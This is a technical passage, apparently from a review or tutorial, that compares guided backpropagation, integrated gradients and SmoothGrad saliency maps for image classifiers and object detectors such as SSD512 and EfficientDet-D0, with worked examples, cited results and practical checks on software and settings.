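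Nie and colleagues estimate that a good copy of the input image, with an error below 0.1, needs at most about a thousand filters when the filters cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. So few are enough because each filter has only 27 values to match. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit takes the whole image as input, and the averaging works far less well. Even with 70,000 hidden units, such a network gave a poorer picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters. Adding more convolutional layers hardly changes the result, because the signals that arrive at the first layer still behave like random draws with mean zero.

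The proof does not cover trained weights, which real detectors have. Nie and colleagues offer a looser account for a trained VGG16 classifier. In their account, first-layer filters respond mostly to edges, so flat patches activate few ReLUs and drop out of the map. Higher layers remove more patches, such as background, leaving a partial copy of the image with the outlines of objects. Nie and colleagues also argue that backpropagating from nearly any unit in the first fully connected layer gives almost the same map, so explaining another class only sums these similar maps with different weights.

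They support the second step by showing that the incoming weights of two randomly picked units have similar histograms. This is suggestive at best, because two units can have the same mix of weights in a different order. Their experiments provide stronger evidence. They compared the maps of two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and the average distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for GBP, both in a trained VGG16 and in one with random weights.

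They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the GBP map hardly changed. The change in the gradient map is weak evidence that it tracks the class, since tiny changes to an image can alter the gradients sharply without changing the label. The GBP result is stronger evidence that GBP maps don't explain the network's decision, because the map stayed almost the same when the decision changed.

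### What happens to the later layers

The last layers of a classifier turn features into a decision, so a map that does not depend on them cannot explain that decision. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied eight methods that modify the backward pass, including GBP, and found that all except DeepLIFT produce maps largely independent of the later layers.

Their main theorem concerns the $z^+$ rule, which several of these methods share and which keeps only positive contributions at each layer. The backward pass is then a product of matrices without negative entries. Under mild conditions, such a product converges to a rank-1 matrix, which turns every incoming signal into a multiple of the same vector.

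A two-by-two matrix shows how fast this can happen. Let every layer multiply the signal by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose one class starts with the signal $(1, 0)$ and another with $(0, 1)$, which are 90 degrees apart. After one layer they are $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, which are 37 degrees apart. After three layers they are $(14, 13)$ and $(13, 14)$, about 4 degrees apart. A saliency map shows relative values, so the two classes would have nearly the same map.

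This theorem does not apply to GBP, although people sometimes cite it against the method. GBP keeps the negative weights and clips the signal only after adding up the weighted terms, so its backward pass is not a product of non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues also say that GBP fails for a different reason, and they refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

Their own case against GBP is experimental. On 200 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the signal at a late layer of VGG16 and ResNet-50 with random vectors and followed pairs of these vectors back towards the image. Two unrelated signals in a large layer start out nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity close to 0. For GBP and most of the other modified methods, the similarity rose to at least 0.99 on the way back, so almost nothing still distinguished the two signals. They also explained the correct class and a random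 class for each photograph. The methods that lost the difference between signals gave almost identical maps for both classes, while the plain gradient and others gave visibly different ones. The randomization tests in the same paper gave results consistent with these findings.

Zheng and colleagues replied to both papers in 2025. Sixt had pointed out an error in the proof of Nie and colleagues' theorem, and Nie and colleagues had acknowledged it. Zheng and colleagues proved a similar result under a weaker assumption, that the weights have mean zero and are equally likely to point in any direction. In their tests, weights drawn from a ring, which meet this assumption, copied the image about as well as normally distributed ones. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which point more often towards the corners of a cube, copied it clearly less well.

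A second theorem covers networks with several layers. It assumes that the weight vectors within a layer have equal length and are orthogonal. Random networks nearly meet this condition. The trained VGG16 departed from it, and its maps resembled the input less.

They also dispute that GBP maps are insensitive to later layers. When they deleted most of the weights in the upper layers, leaving 0.25% of the input units in a linear layer and one row and one column of each convolution filter, the maps lost much of their content. The experiment is sound, but it supports only the claim that GBP needs enough units in the upper layers to average over. Random units serve nearly as well as trained ones, so the result is not evidence that the map reflects what those layers learned. It is also a weak objection to Sixt and colleagues where GBP is concerned, since their theorem never covered the method.

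In their reply, Zheng and colleagues also propose a new reading of GBP maps, in which a map shows the information from the image that the network uses rather than a score for each pixel. They tested this by rescaling the maps to normal pixel values and feeding them back into a classifier that was 92.47% accurate on small images. The classifier was wrong less often on images whose maps produced much the same evidence for the class as the originals did. This makes a GBP map a useful summary of the information that survives the filtering, but it does not show which pixels raised the score for a class such as "dog".

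All these experiments used classifiers, and the problem can be harder to see in detectors. In SSD512, the logit of one anchor box depends directly on a small window of one feature map. The backward signal starts in that window and spreads over the corresponding part of the image. The maps for the dog and the frisbee will therefore highlight different regions even if GBP ignores the class altogether. Padmanabhan and colleagues observe that their maps highlight different regions for different objects, which is reassuring about position but leaves open whether the maps depend on the class. Comparing the maps for the dog and cat logits of the same anchor box would test this.

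### EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs to change

GBP changes the backward pass only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. According to *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021), EfficientDet instead uses the swish activation, $z/(1 + e^{-z})$.

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, mention the consequence while explaining why their GBP maps for this detector look noisy. Without ReLUs nothing blocks the negative signals, so GBP acts "similar to the Gradients method". If the code alters only ReLUs, the two are in fact identical. The names in their results then mean different things for different detectors:

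| Name in the results | SSD512 and Faster R-CNN | EfficientDet-D0 |
|---|---|---|
| GBP | Guided backpropagation | Plain gradient |
| SGBP | GBP averaged over noisy images | Plain gradient averaged over noisy images (SmoothGrad) |
| IG | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
| SIG | IG averaged over noisy images | IG averaged over noisy images |

The map described earlier, in which Padmanabhan and colleagues saw a long tail when EfficientDet-D0 mistook a dog for a cat, was therefore a plain gradient map and should be relabeled. It is subject to the usual gradient problems of speckle and saturation, but not to the criticisms by Nie and by Sixt or to the dependence on the target's sign.

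The problem is worse for comparisons between detectors. If GBP scores better on EfficientDet-D0 than on SSD512, EfficientDet-D0 may be easier to explain, or the plain gradient may be a better method than GBP, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. IG and SIG avoid this problem because neither alters the backward pass. Adding the plain gradient as a fifth method on SSD512 and Faster R-CNN would separate the two effects for GBP.

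GBP is difficult to extend to swish because swish has no clear on and off states. Swish multiplies a backward signal by 1.09 at $z = 2$, by 0.26 at $z = -0.5$ and by −0.09 at $z = -2$. Blocking the signal wherever $z$ is negative would discard the roughly one quarter that swish passes at $z = -0.5$. A rule for clipping negative signals would have to specify whether to clip before or after the sign reversal at $z = -2$. Any such rule would be a new method that needs its own tests. Replacing swish with ReLU in the trained detector would be worse, because the map would then explain a different network.

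### Checking what the software did

A map labelled GBP may be a plain gradient map and still look normal. Captum, the PyTorch library, computes the ordinary gradient and overrides it at ReLU modules, which are ReLUs built into the model as named components. Many programmers call ReLU as a function instead, and Captum's documentation warns that it does not override the gradient properly in that case. A detector with ReLU modules in its backbone and function calls in its prediction layers would get GBP in the backbone and the plain gradient in the prediction layers. A detector with no ReLU modules would get only the plain gradient. Xplique's *Guided Backpropagation* also describes changing the gradient at the ReLUs.

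Counting ReLUs in the code can also make GBP seem to have an effect where it has none. In EfficientDet's feature network, Tan and colleagues use a ReLU to keep the learned mixing weights from becoming negative. These weights do not depend on the image, so the signal propagated back to the pixels does not pass through that ReLU, and applying GBP there does not change the map.

The surest way to check whether guided backpropagation (GBP) took effect is to compute the GBP map and the plain gradient map for the same detection and target score, then subtract one from the other. If the difference is zero everywhere, GBP had no effect. A nonzero difference can also result when the software changed only some of the ReLUs, so the user still has to find out which ones it changed. A simple way is to print the modified layers and compare them with the detector's code.

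Recent YOLO versions and RT-DETR, a transformer detector, need this check for each release and backbone, since the backbone, feature network and prediction layers can use different activations. If a detector combines ReLUs with smoother activations, GBP clips the signal in some layers but not others. The theory of Nie and colleagues assumes ReLUs throughout, so it gives little guidance on what such a map shows. Anyone who publishes one should state which activations the detector uses and include the plain gradient map beside it.

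## Computing integrated gradients maps

Integrated gradients (IG) runs the ordinary backward pass on many images along a straight line from the baseline image $x'$ to the photograph $x$. With a black baseline, these images are simply darker copies of the photograph. For a target score $S$, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines the attribution of pixel value $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

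The integral is the pixel's average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the amount by which the pixel changes. Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With the exact integral, the attributions add up to the change in the score between the two images:

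$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = S(x) - S(x')$$

This property, completeness, follows from the chain rule. At any point on the line from the baseline to the photograph, the slope of the score is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's gradient times its total change. Integrating that slope along the line gives the whole change in the score.

### When the score has gone flat

Averaging the gradient along a line corrects for saturation. Take a network with one input pixel, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. It rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map shows the pixel as irrelevant. GBP also gives 0, because the ReLU's input is −1 and the ReLU blocks the gradient. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the pixel changes by 2, so the attribution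 is their product, 1, which equals the full change in $f$.

The outputs of real networks flatten in the same way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, scaled the brightness of thirty photographs from zero to normal and recorded an image classifier's probability for its top class. The probability flattened for every photograph, and for most of them by about 20% brightness. The logits flattened too, so softmax was not the only cause.

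They also tested whether the gradients at full brightness were misleading. For a photograph labelled "reflex camera", the brightest parts of the gradient map were to the left of and above the camera. Blacking out those areas raised the score slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the high score did not depend on them.

### The axioms, and where guided backpropagation fails

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies IG by properties that an attribution method should have, partly because its authors found no experiment that could separate a bad explanation from a badly behaved network. Besides completeness, the main ones are:

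- **Sensitivity.** If the image and the baseline differ in a single pixel and their scores differ, that pixel must get a nonzero attribution. A second part of the axiom requires zero for any pixel that never affects the score.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same map, however they compute it.

GBP fails all of these. For sensitivity, the paper uses the network

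$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

With $x_1 = 3$, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers $f$ from 2 to 1. At $(3, 1)$, the signal that reaches the inner ReLU of $x_2$ is −1, so GBP blocks it and gives $x_2$ an attribution of 0. IG gives $x_2$ an attribution of −1 when the baseline is $(3, 0)$. When the baseline is $(0, 0)$, IG attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$, which add up to $f(3, 1) = 1$.

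GBP violates the other requirements on an even smaller network. The network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is always zero. At $x = 1$, GBP blocks the negative branch and passes the positive one, so its map is 1 for a pixel that has no effect. Deleting both branches leaves the function the same but makes the map 0.

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) traces such failures to methods that pass messages through the network's structure. One example is a batch normalisation layer next to a convolution, a pair that engineers often merge before deployment. Merging them does not affect GBP, because GBP changes only the ReLUs, but rearranging the ReLUs can affect it.

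The plain gradient depends only on the function, so it is implementation invariant, but saturation makes it fail the first part of sensitivity. The comparison in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* comes out as follows:

| | Nonzero for a pixel that changes the score | Zero for an irrelevant pixel | Implementation invariance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No | Yes | Yes | No |
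| GBP | No | No | No | No |
| IG | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For EfficientDet-D0, where GBP is the plain gradient under another name, the first row applies.

IG is also linear in the target score, so the map for $l_{\mathrm{cat}} - l_{\mathrm{dog}}$ is the cat map minus the dog map, and the map for a box's width is the $x_{\max}$ map minus the $x_{\min}$ map. Reversing the sign of an edge coordinate only reverses the sign of its map, so IG avoids GBP's uneven treatment of left and right edges.

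IG and the Shapley-Shubik method from economics both satisfy the axioms above but can give different attributions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley-Shubik averages over every order of switching the inputs on and gives each input half. The IG paper concedes that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

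### Checking the number of steps

Completeness lets the user check whether $m$ is large enough. The user runs the detector on the photograph and on the baseline, reads the target score from the same anchor box both times, and subtracts the baseline score from the photograph score. The attributions, summed over all pixels and colour channels, should be close to that difference. If the dog logit is 3 on the photograph and −5 on the black image, the sum should be 8, so a sum of 7.2 is 10% too low.

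The one-pixel network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ shows the size of the error. With eight steps from 0 to 2, sampled at the end of each step, only three points lie below 1, where the gradient is 1. The fourth is exactly at the corner, where software usually returns a gradient of 0. The sum is therefore $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$ instead of 1. A hundred steps give 0.98. Sampling the middle of each step gives exactly 1 with eight steps, so the error depends on the placement of the points as well as their number.

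*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Early saturation is a reason to use more than 20, because if most of the change in the model's output happens below 20% brightness, only four of 20 equal steps fall in that range.

A map can be wrong even when its total is correct, because an error of 0.3 at one pixel can cancel an error of −0.3 at another. Doubling the number of steps and comparing the two maps pixel by pixel reveals these errors.

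With torchvision's Faster R-CNN, the attributions can fail to add up to the difference in score between the photograph and the baseline, however many steps the user takes. The region proposals shift on darker copies of the photograph, which changes the score, but the gradients don't include this effect. Keeping the proposals fixed at every step solves the problem.

IG takes more computation than GBP. At each step, one forward pass serves all the target scores, but each score needs its own backward pass. With 50 steps, explaining one detection's class logit and four box edges takes 50 forward and 250 backward passes.

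### What the sum means for a box

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the score itself. This works for a class probability, which should be close to zero on a black image. Zero is not neutral in the same way for logits and box edges, since a logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5 in a detector with sigmoid outputs, and a left-edge coordinate of zero is the left border of the image. Their attributions are therefore shares of the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

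The anchor box that produced the detection also gives a left edge on the blank image, even though the detector would discard that box for its low confidence. Suppose $x_{\min}$ is 0.30 on the photograph and 0.36 on the blank image. The attributions then sum to −0.06, so on an image 512 pixels wide, the contents of the photograph moved the edge about 31 pixels to the left. The map divides that movement among the input pixels but does not explain why the edge is at 0.30.

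The starting value of 0.36 comes from the anchor's position and the offsets that the network predicts for the blank image. A neighbouring anchor could predict the same final edge of 0.30 but start from 0.34 on the blank image. Its attributions would then sum to −0.04, and its map could look different even though the visible box is the same. A published coordinate map should therefore include the anchor and its value on the baseline.

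The effects of different pixels can cancel, giving a sum near zero. If the edge is at 0.30 on both images, some pixels may have pushed it 0.05 to the left and others 0.05 to the right. The percentage error in the step check is then useless because it divides by zero. An absolute limit works better, such as one pixel, or about 0.002 in normalised coordinates for a 512-pixel image.

### What is lost without the signs

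*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. Many saliency maps show absolute values, which removes that meaning. Suppose one group of pixels contributes −0.10 to the left edge and another contributes 0.04. The signed total is −0.06, the actual movement. The absolute values add up to 0.14, which does not correspond to any movement of the box, and the map no longer shows which pixels moved the edge outwards.

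Taking absolute values in a class map removes the information about whether a pixel supported the label or counted against it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* includes a map for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retina photographs. The rims of the lesions have positive attributions and the interiors have negative ones, which the paper interprets as the network focusing on the boundary. Absolute values would show each lesion as one bright patch.

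IG multiplies the gradient by the pixel's change from the baseline, so a positive value always means that the change raised the score. Smilkov and colleagues argue for dropping signs because a dark ball on a bright background reverses the gradient, but this argument doesn't apply to IG.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026) provide some evidence in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* that these signs are informative. They ranked pixels by absolute attribution or by positive attribution only, then scored each ranking by adding and removing pixels (higher is better). On ViT-B/16, a transformer classifier, IG scored 0.164 with absolute values and 0.209 with positive values. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.080 and 0.076. SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradients, fell from 0.165 to 0.020 on ResNet-50 when the ranking used only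 positive values. The sign of a plain gradient is therefore a poor indicator of whether a pixel supports the class.

For colour images, only the signed sum of a pixel's channel attributions preserves completeness. If the three channels have attributions of 3, −2 and 0, adding them gives 1, while taking absolute values first gives 5.

### Choosing the baseline

With a black baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and gets no attribution, whatever its gradient. If the photograph shows a black dog on bright grass, the fur gets almost no attribution, and any attribution for the contrast goes to the grass. A white baseline has the same problem with white objects. If the detector first subtracts an average colour from the image, a baseline of zeros is grey rather than black, and grey pixels get no attribution.

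Changing the baseline changes both the map and the comparison it explains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, where two baselines produce different attributions, each correct for its baseline. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, each input gets one half. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline.

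A blurred baseline keeps the photograph's colours, so flat areas of any colour barely change along the line and get almost no attribution, while edges and texture get most of it. The detector may also still find the dog in the blurred copy. If it puts the left edge of the dog's box at 0.31 there, the attributions sum to only −0.01 and explain just that small change in position. Random noise differs from the photograph at nearly every pixel, but each random image gives a somewhat different map. A common remedy is to average the maps from several baselines. Expected Gradients does this with equal weights, and its attributions add up to the score on the photograph minus the average score on the baselines.

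*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) measures how the baseline affects plain IG for three image classifiers. The score is 1 if a map ranks every pixel that people marked as part of the object above every other pixel, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random.

| Images | Black | Black and white, averaged | Two random, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
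| Open Images photographs | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| Retina photographs | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |

Random baselines did best on ordinary photographs and worst on retina photographs, possibly because retina photographs have a black surround, where a black baseline automatically gives zero attribution. The differences are small, and the score measures agreement with human outlines, not faithfulness to the classifier. A plain edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier, scored 0.610 on the same ImageNet photographs.

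### Weighted baselines on two detectors

Expected Gradients weights good and poor baselines equally. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, instead weight the baselines separately for each image. They compute an IG map from each baseline and find how many of its top-ranked pixels they must mask to halve the model's score. Baselines that require fewer masked pixels get more weight; one that requires 1,000 counts twice as much as one that requires 2,000. The combined attributions add up to the image's score minus the weighted average of the baseline scores.

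Most of their experiments use classifiers, but one covers two detectors, the one-stage, anchor-based RetinaNet and the transformer RT-DETR. The target was the class logit of the most confident detection, read from the same anchor or query throughout. They used 80 COCO images of 640 by 640 pixels, 20 steps per map and six baselines: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners, and two random-noise images. They kept only detections with a confidence of at least 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.1 with the annotated object.

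| Detector | Score | Expected Gradients | Weighted IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.0941 | 0.0782 |
| RetinaNet | Overlap with the object (higher is better) | 0.3889 | 0.3983 |
| RT-DETR | Deletion | 0.0142 | 0.0127 |
| RT-DETR | Overlap with the object | 0.3659 | 0.4249 |

The deletion score tracks the detector's confidence as the top-ranked pixels are removed. It improved by 17% on RetinaNet and by 11% on RT-DETR. Some of this gain follows from the method's design, because it gives more weight to baselines whose maps do well when their top pixels are removed. The overlap score, a more independent check, improved by 16% on RT-DETR but only 2% on RetinaNet. Tran and colleagues nevertheless describe the detector gains as roughly 10 to 17%.

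The significance tests cover the classifiers but not the detectors. The detector experiment also doesn't include IG with a single black baseline, so it can't show whether using six baselines was worthwhile, and it doesn't cover box coordinates. The weighting is also slow, taking 3.45 seconds per image on classifiers compared with 0.60 for Expected Gradients. The detector experiment is modest evidence that equal weights are not the best choice for class maps.

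### Where the speckle comes from

IG maps often have bright dots scattered over the background. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that, on the line from the baseline to the image, the full gradient is often about ten times larger than its component along that line. Only this component contributes to the change in score. In one of their examples, the score hardly changed beyond 30% brightness, while the gradients stayed large.

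Two background pixels are enough to produce the effect. Suppose both rise by 1 between the baseline and the photograph, and their gradients stay at 5 and −5. Their effects on the score cancel along the whole path, but IG gives them attributions of 5 and −5, which appear as two bright dots on a map of absolute values. The attributions sum to the correct total of zero, so the step check doesn't detect the dots. Using more steps doesn't remove them because they are present in the exact integral.

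Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the gradients tend to stay aligned from one step to the next, so the dots accumulate. If the gradients pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel within each pixel. One remedy is to average over noisy copies of the image, as smoothed IG and the related SmoothTaylor do. Another is to take a different path from the baseline to the image.

Guided IG, which is unrelated to guided backpropagation, takes a route that departs from the straight line between the baseline and the image. At each step it changes only the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute gradients, so pixels with large gradients change only once their gradients have fallen or no other pixels are left. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this rule backwards. With a black baseline, Guided IG raised agreement with human outlines from 0.655 to 0.712 on ImageNet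 photographs but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.619 on retina photographs. Forcing the route back to the straight line at 20 points raised the retina result to 0.863. How far to depart from the straight line is therefore another setting that depends on the images.

### New paths in 2026

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, move from the baseline to the photograph by adding large shapes first and fine detail last. They subtract the baseline from the photograph and use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to split the result into simple patterns of different strengths. Strong patterns tend to contain large shapes, and weak ones tend to contain texture and noise. With the recommended setting, the strongest pattern fades in over the first 40% of the path, a pattern half as strong between 30% and 70%, and the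 weakest over the last 40%. Kim and colleagues abbreviate their method as SIG, which is easy to confuse with smoothed integrated gradients.

This path also changes the attribution of black pixels. On the straight line, a pixel that is black in both the baseline and the input stays black throughout and gets zero attribution. A partial sum of patterns usually gives the pixel some other value along the way, so it can get a nonzero attribution even with a black baseline. It is unclear whether that attribution reflects the pixel's importance or only how the patterns overlap.

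Murphy and Shrestha replace each image on the path with a cloud of noisy images. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts from pure noise and gradually concentrates the cloud around the photograph, stopping while a little noise remains. At each step it differentiates the average score over the cloud. They designed it this way because plain IG can pick up features of the network far from the photograph. In a two-dimensional test, they moved a small bump in the function around while keeping the input fixed. The IG attributions changed sharply when the bump crossed IG's straight path, even though it was far from the input, while the Reveal-IG attributions changed less.

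Both papers tested classifiers by inserting and deleting pixels. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method and ranking | Classifier | Plain IG | New path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral IG | VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Spectral IG | ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.342 |
| Spectral IG | InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.378 |
| Reveal-IG, absolute values | ResNet-50 | 0.080 | 0.196 |
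| Reveal-IG, positive values only | ResNet-50 | 0.076 | 0.234 |
| Reveal-IG, absolute values | ViT-B/16 | 0.164 | 0.377 |
| Reveal-IG, positive values only | ViT-B/16 | 0.209 | 0.495 |

The two methods can't be ranked from these numbers because the papers used different networks and test procedures. The gains over plain IG are large on ImageNet but vary with the data. For VGG16 on photographs of flowers, Spectral IG scored 0.322 and plain IG 0.318.

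Murphy and Shrestha also tested whether the summed attributions of a random group of pixels predict the change in the logit when those pixels are removed. On ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.020 for IG and 0.080 for Reveal-IG. Completeness guarantees the sum of the attributions over the whole image, but with either method, the sum over a random part of the image predicts very little of the change in the logit when that part is removed.

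Spectral IG is easier to try on a detector than Reveal-IG. It takes about 16% longer than plain IG and keeps completeness in its usual form, so the step check works as before. Reveal-IG takes about seven times as long, and its attributions sum to a difference between two averages. If a box's left edge averages 0.31 over the slightly noisy copies and 0.37 over pure noise, the attributions sum to −0.06, even though the detector places that edge at 0.30 on the clean photograph.

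## Smoothing either map by averaging over noisy images

SmoothGrad reduces the speckle in a pixel map by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for plain gradients. They reasoned that if a derivative jumps around within a tiny neighbourhood of the image, its local average means more than its value at one point. If $M(x)$ is the map that some method gives for the image $x$, the smoothed map is

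$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Each $\epsilon_j$ is a fresh set of random numbers, one for every colour value of every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The user chooses the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies $n$.

$M$ can be any gradient-based method. For smoothed guided backpropagation (SGBP), the software adds noise to the image, runs the detector forward, runs the GBP backward pass for the target score, and stores the map. It repeats this $n$ times with new noise and averages the stored maps.

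Smoothed integrated gradients (SIG) computes a separate IG map for each noisy copy, following a path from the same baseline image to that copy, and then averages the maps. This differs from averaging over several random baselines, which changes where the path starts rather than where it ends.

### Noise level and number of copies

Smilkov and colleagues measure the noise level as $\sigma$ divided by the range of the pixel values. They tried several levels on the image classifier Inception v3, with 50 noisy copies at each level, and judged the maps by eye. Noise of 10% to 20% best balanced the sharpness of the map with preserving the structure of the image, though the best level varied from image to image. They saw little change above 50 copies.

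The small gain from extra copies is to be expected. If a pixel's derivative varies between copies with a standard deviation of $s$, the random error in the average over $n$ copies is about $s/\sqrt{n}$. This is $0.22s$ for 20 copies, $0.14s$ for 50 and $0.07s$ for 200, so going from 50 to 200 copies takes four times as much computation and only halves an error that is already small.

The noise level is easy to get wrong because the right $\sigma$ depends on how the software scales pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, 10% noise means $\sigma = 0.1$, but on a scale from 0 to 255 it means $\sigma = 25.5$. The documentation for DEEL's Xplique gives defaults of 50 copies and $\sigma = 0.2$, where $\sigma$ is a plain standard deviation. That is 20% noise on the first scale but 0.08% on the second, which gives almost no smoothing. To compare two detectors that scale their inputs differently, a user has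 to convert $\sigma$ for each.

Noise also pushes pixels outside the valid range. Half the noisy copies of a black pixel are darker than black, while a mid-grey pixel leaves the range in only about 1% of copies at $\sigma = 0.2$ on the 0 to 1 scale. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range values add noise to the map, and adapts the sampling to address this. It puts their share as high as 12.6% in its experiment. Clipping the noisy pixels to the valid range makes black pixels brighter, by 0.08 on average at $\sigma = 0.2$.

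Padmanabhan and colleagues repeat the advice to use 10% to 20% noise but don't report the noise level they used, the number of noisy copies, the number of IG steps or the baseline. Their formula has a single noise level, but the text describes averaging maps from different noise levels, which would be a different procedure. Readers therefore can't reproduce the SGBP and SIG maps from the paper alone. The code is public, and anyone who reruns it should publish the settings of the version they ran.

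### The gradient of a blurred score

For plain gradients, the smoothed map has an exact meaning. Let $\tilde{S}(x)$ be the average target score over all possible noisy copies of $x$. This is a blurred version of the score, in which every image takes on the average score of its neighbours. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sets out, under mild conditions the order of averaging and differentiating makes no difference:

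$$\nabla \tilde{S}(x) = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[S(x+\epsilon)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\nabla S(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

The average of the gradients over $n$ copies is an estimate of the right-hand side, so SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the blurred score.

The one-pixel network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from the previous section shows the effect. Its slope is 1 below $x = 1$ and 0 above, so the gradient at $x = 1.2$ is 0. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a noisy copy falls below 1 when the noise is more than one standard deviation below its mean, which happens 16% of the time. The smoothed gradient is therefore about 0.16.

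This helps only because 1.2 is close to the corner. At $x = 2$ the corner is five standard deviations away, and the smoothed gradient is practically 0. Smoothing helps even less when a score has saturated with the brightness of the whole image. Independent noise on the 786,432 colour values of a 512 by 512 image almost cancels out in the average brightness. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the average varies by only about 0.0002, so the noisy copies stay far from the dark images where the score was still rising. IG's path passes through those images if it starts from a black baseline.

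The identity holds only for signed gradients. Suppose a background pixel has a gradient of 5 on half the copies and −5 on the other half. The signed average is 0, and the blurred score is flat in that direction. If the software takes absolute values first, the average is 5 and the pixel stays bright however many copies the user adds. The result is no longer the gradient of any blurred version of the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* writes the SmoothGrad formula with the absolute value inside the average and warns of this consequence. To get an unsigned picture without this problem, a user can average first and take absolute values afterwards.

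SGBP doesn't have this interpretation because a GBP map is not the gradient of the score. In the network used earlier to compare the backward rules, $f(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, GBP always blocks the signal from the second term, so its maps are the gradients of $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ alone. Averaging them gives the gradient of a blurred version of that term. At $(1, 1)$ with $\sigma = 0.2$, SGBP gives $(2, 2)$ and SmoothGrad gives $(2, -1)$. More copies don't help, because every copy has the same error. In a deeper network, the GBP maps are usually not the gradients of any function.

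EfficientDet-D0 is an exception because its SGBP map is an ordinary SmoothGrad map, which estimates the gradient of a blurred score if the software averages signed values.

### What smoothed integrated gradients adds up to

For each noisy copy, the IG attributions sum to the score on that copy minus the score on the baseline. Averaging over the copies gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{SIG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S(x + \epsilon_j) - S(x').$$

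SIG therefore divides up the average score on the noisy images, and not the score on the photograph. In the one-pixel example with a baseline of 0, the average of $f$ over the noisy copies is about 0.983, because a few of them fall below the corner. That is also the SIG attribution. The results for all the methods at $x = 1.2$ are as follows:

| Method | Without smoothing | Averaged over noisy copies, $\sigma = 0.2$ |
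|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.16 |
| GBP | 0 | 0 |
| IG | 1 | 0.983 |

GBP stays at 0 because the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1 on every copy, and the rule blocks it every time.

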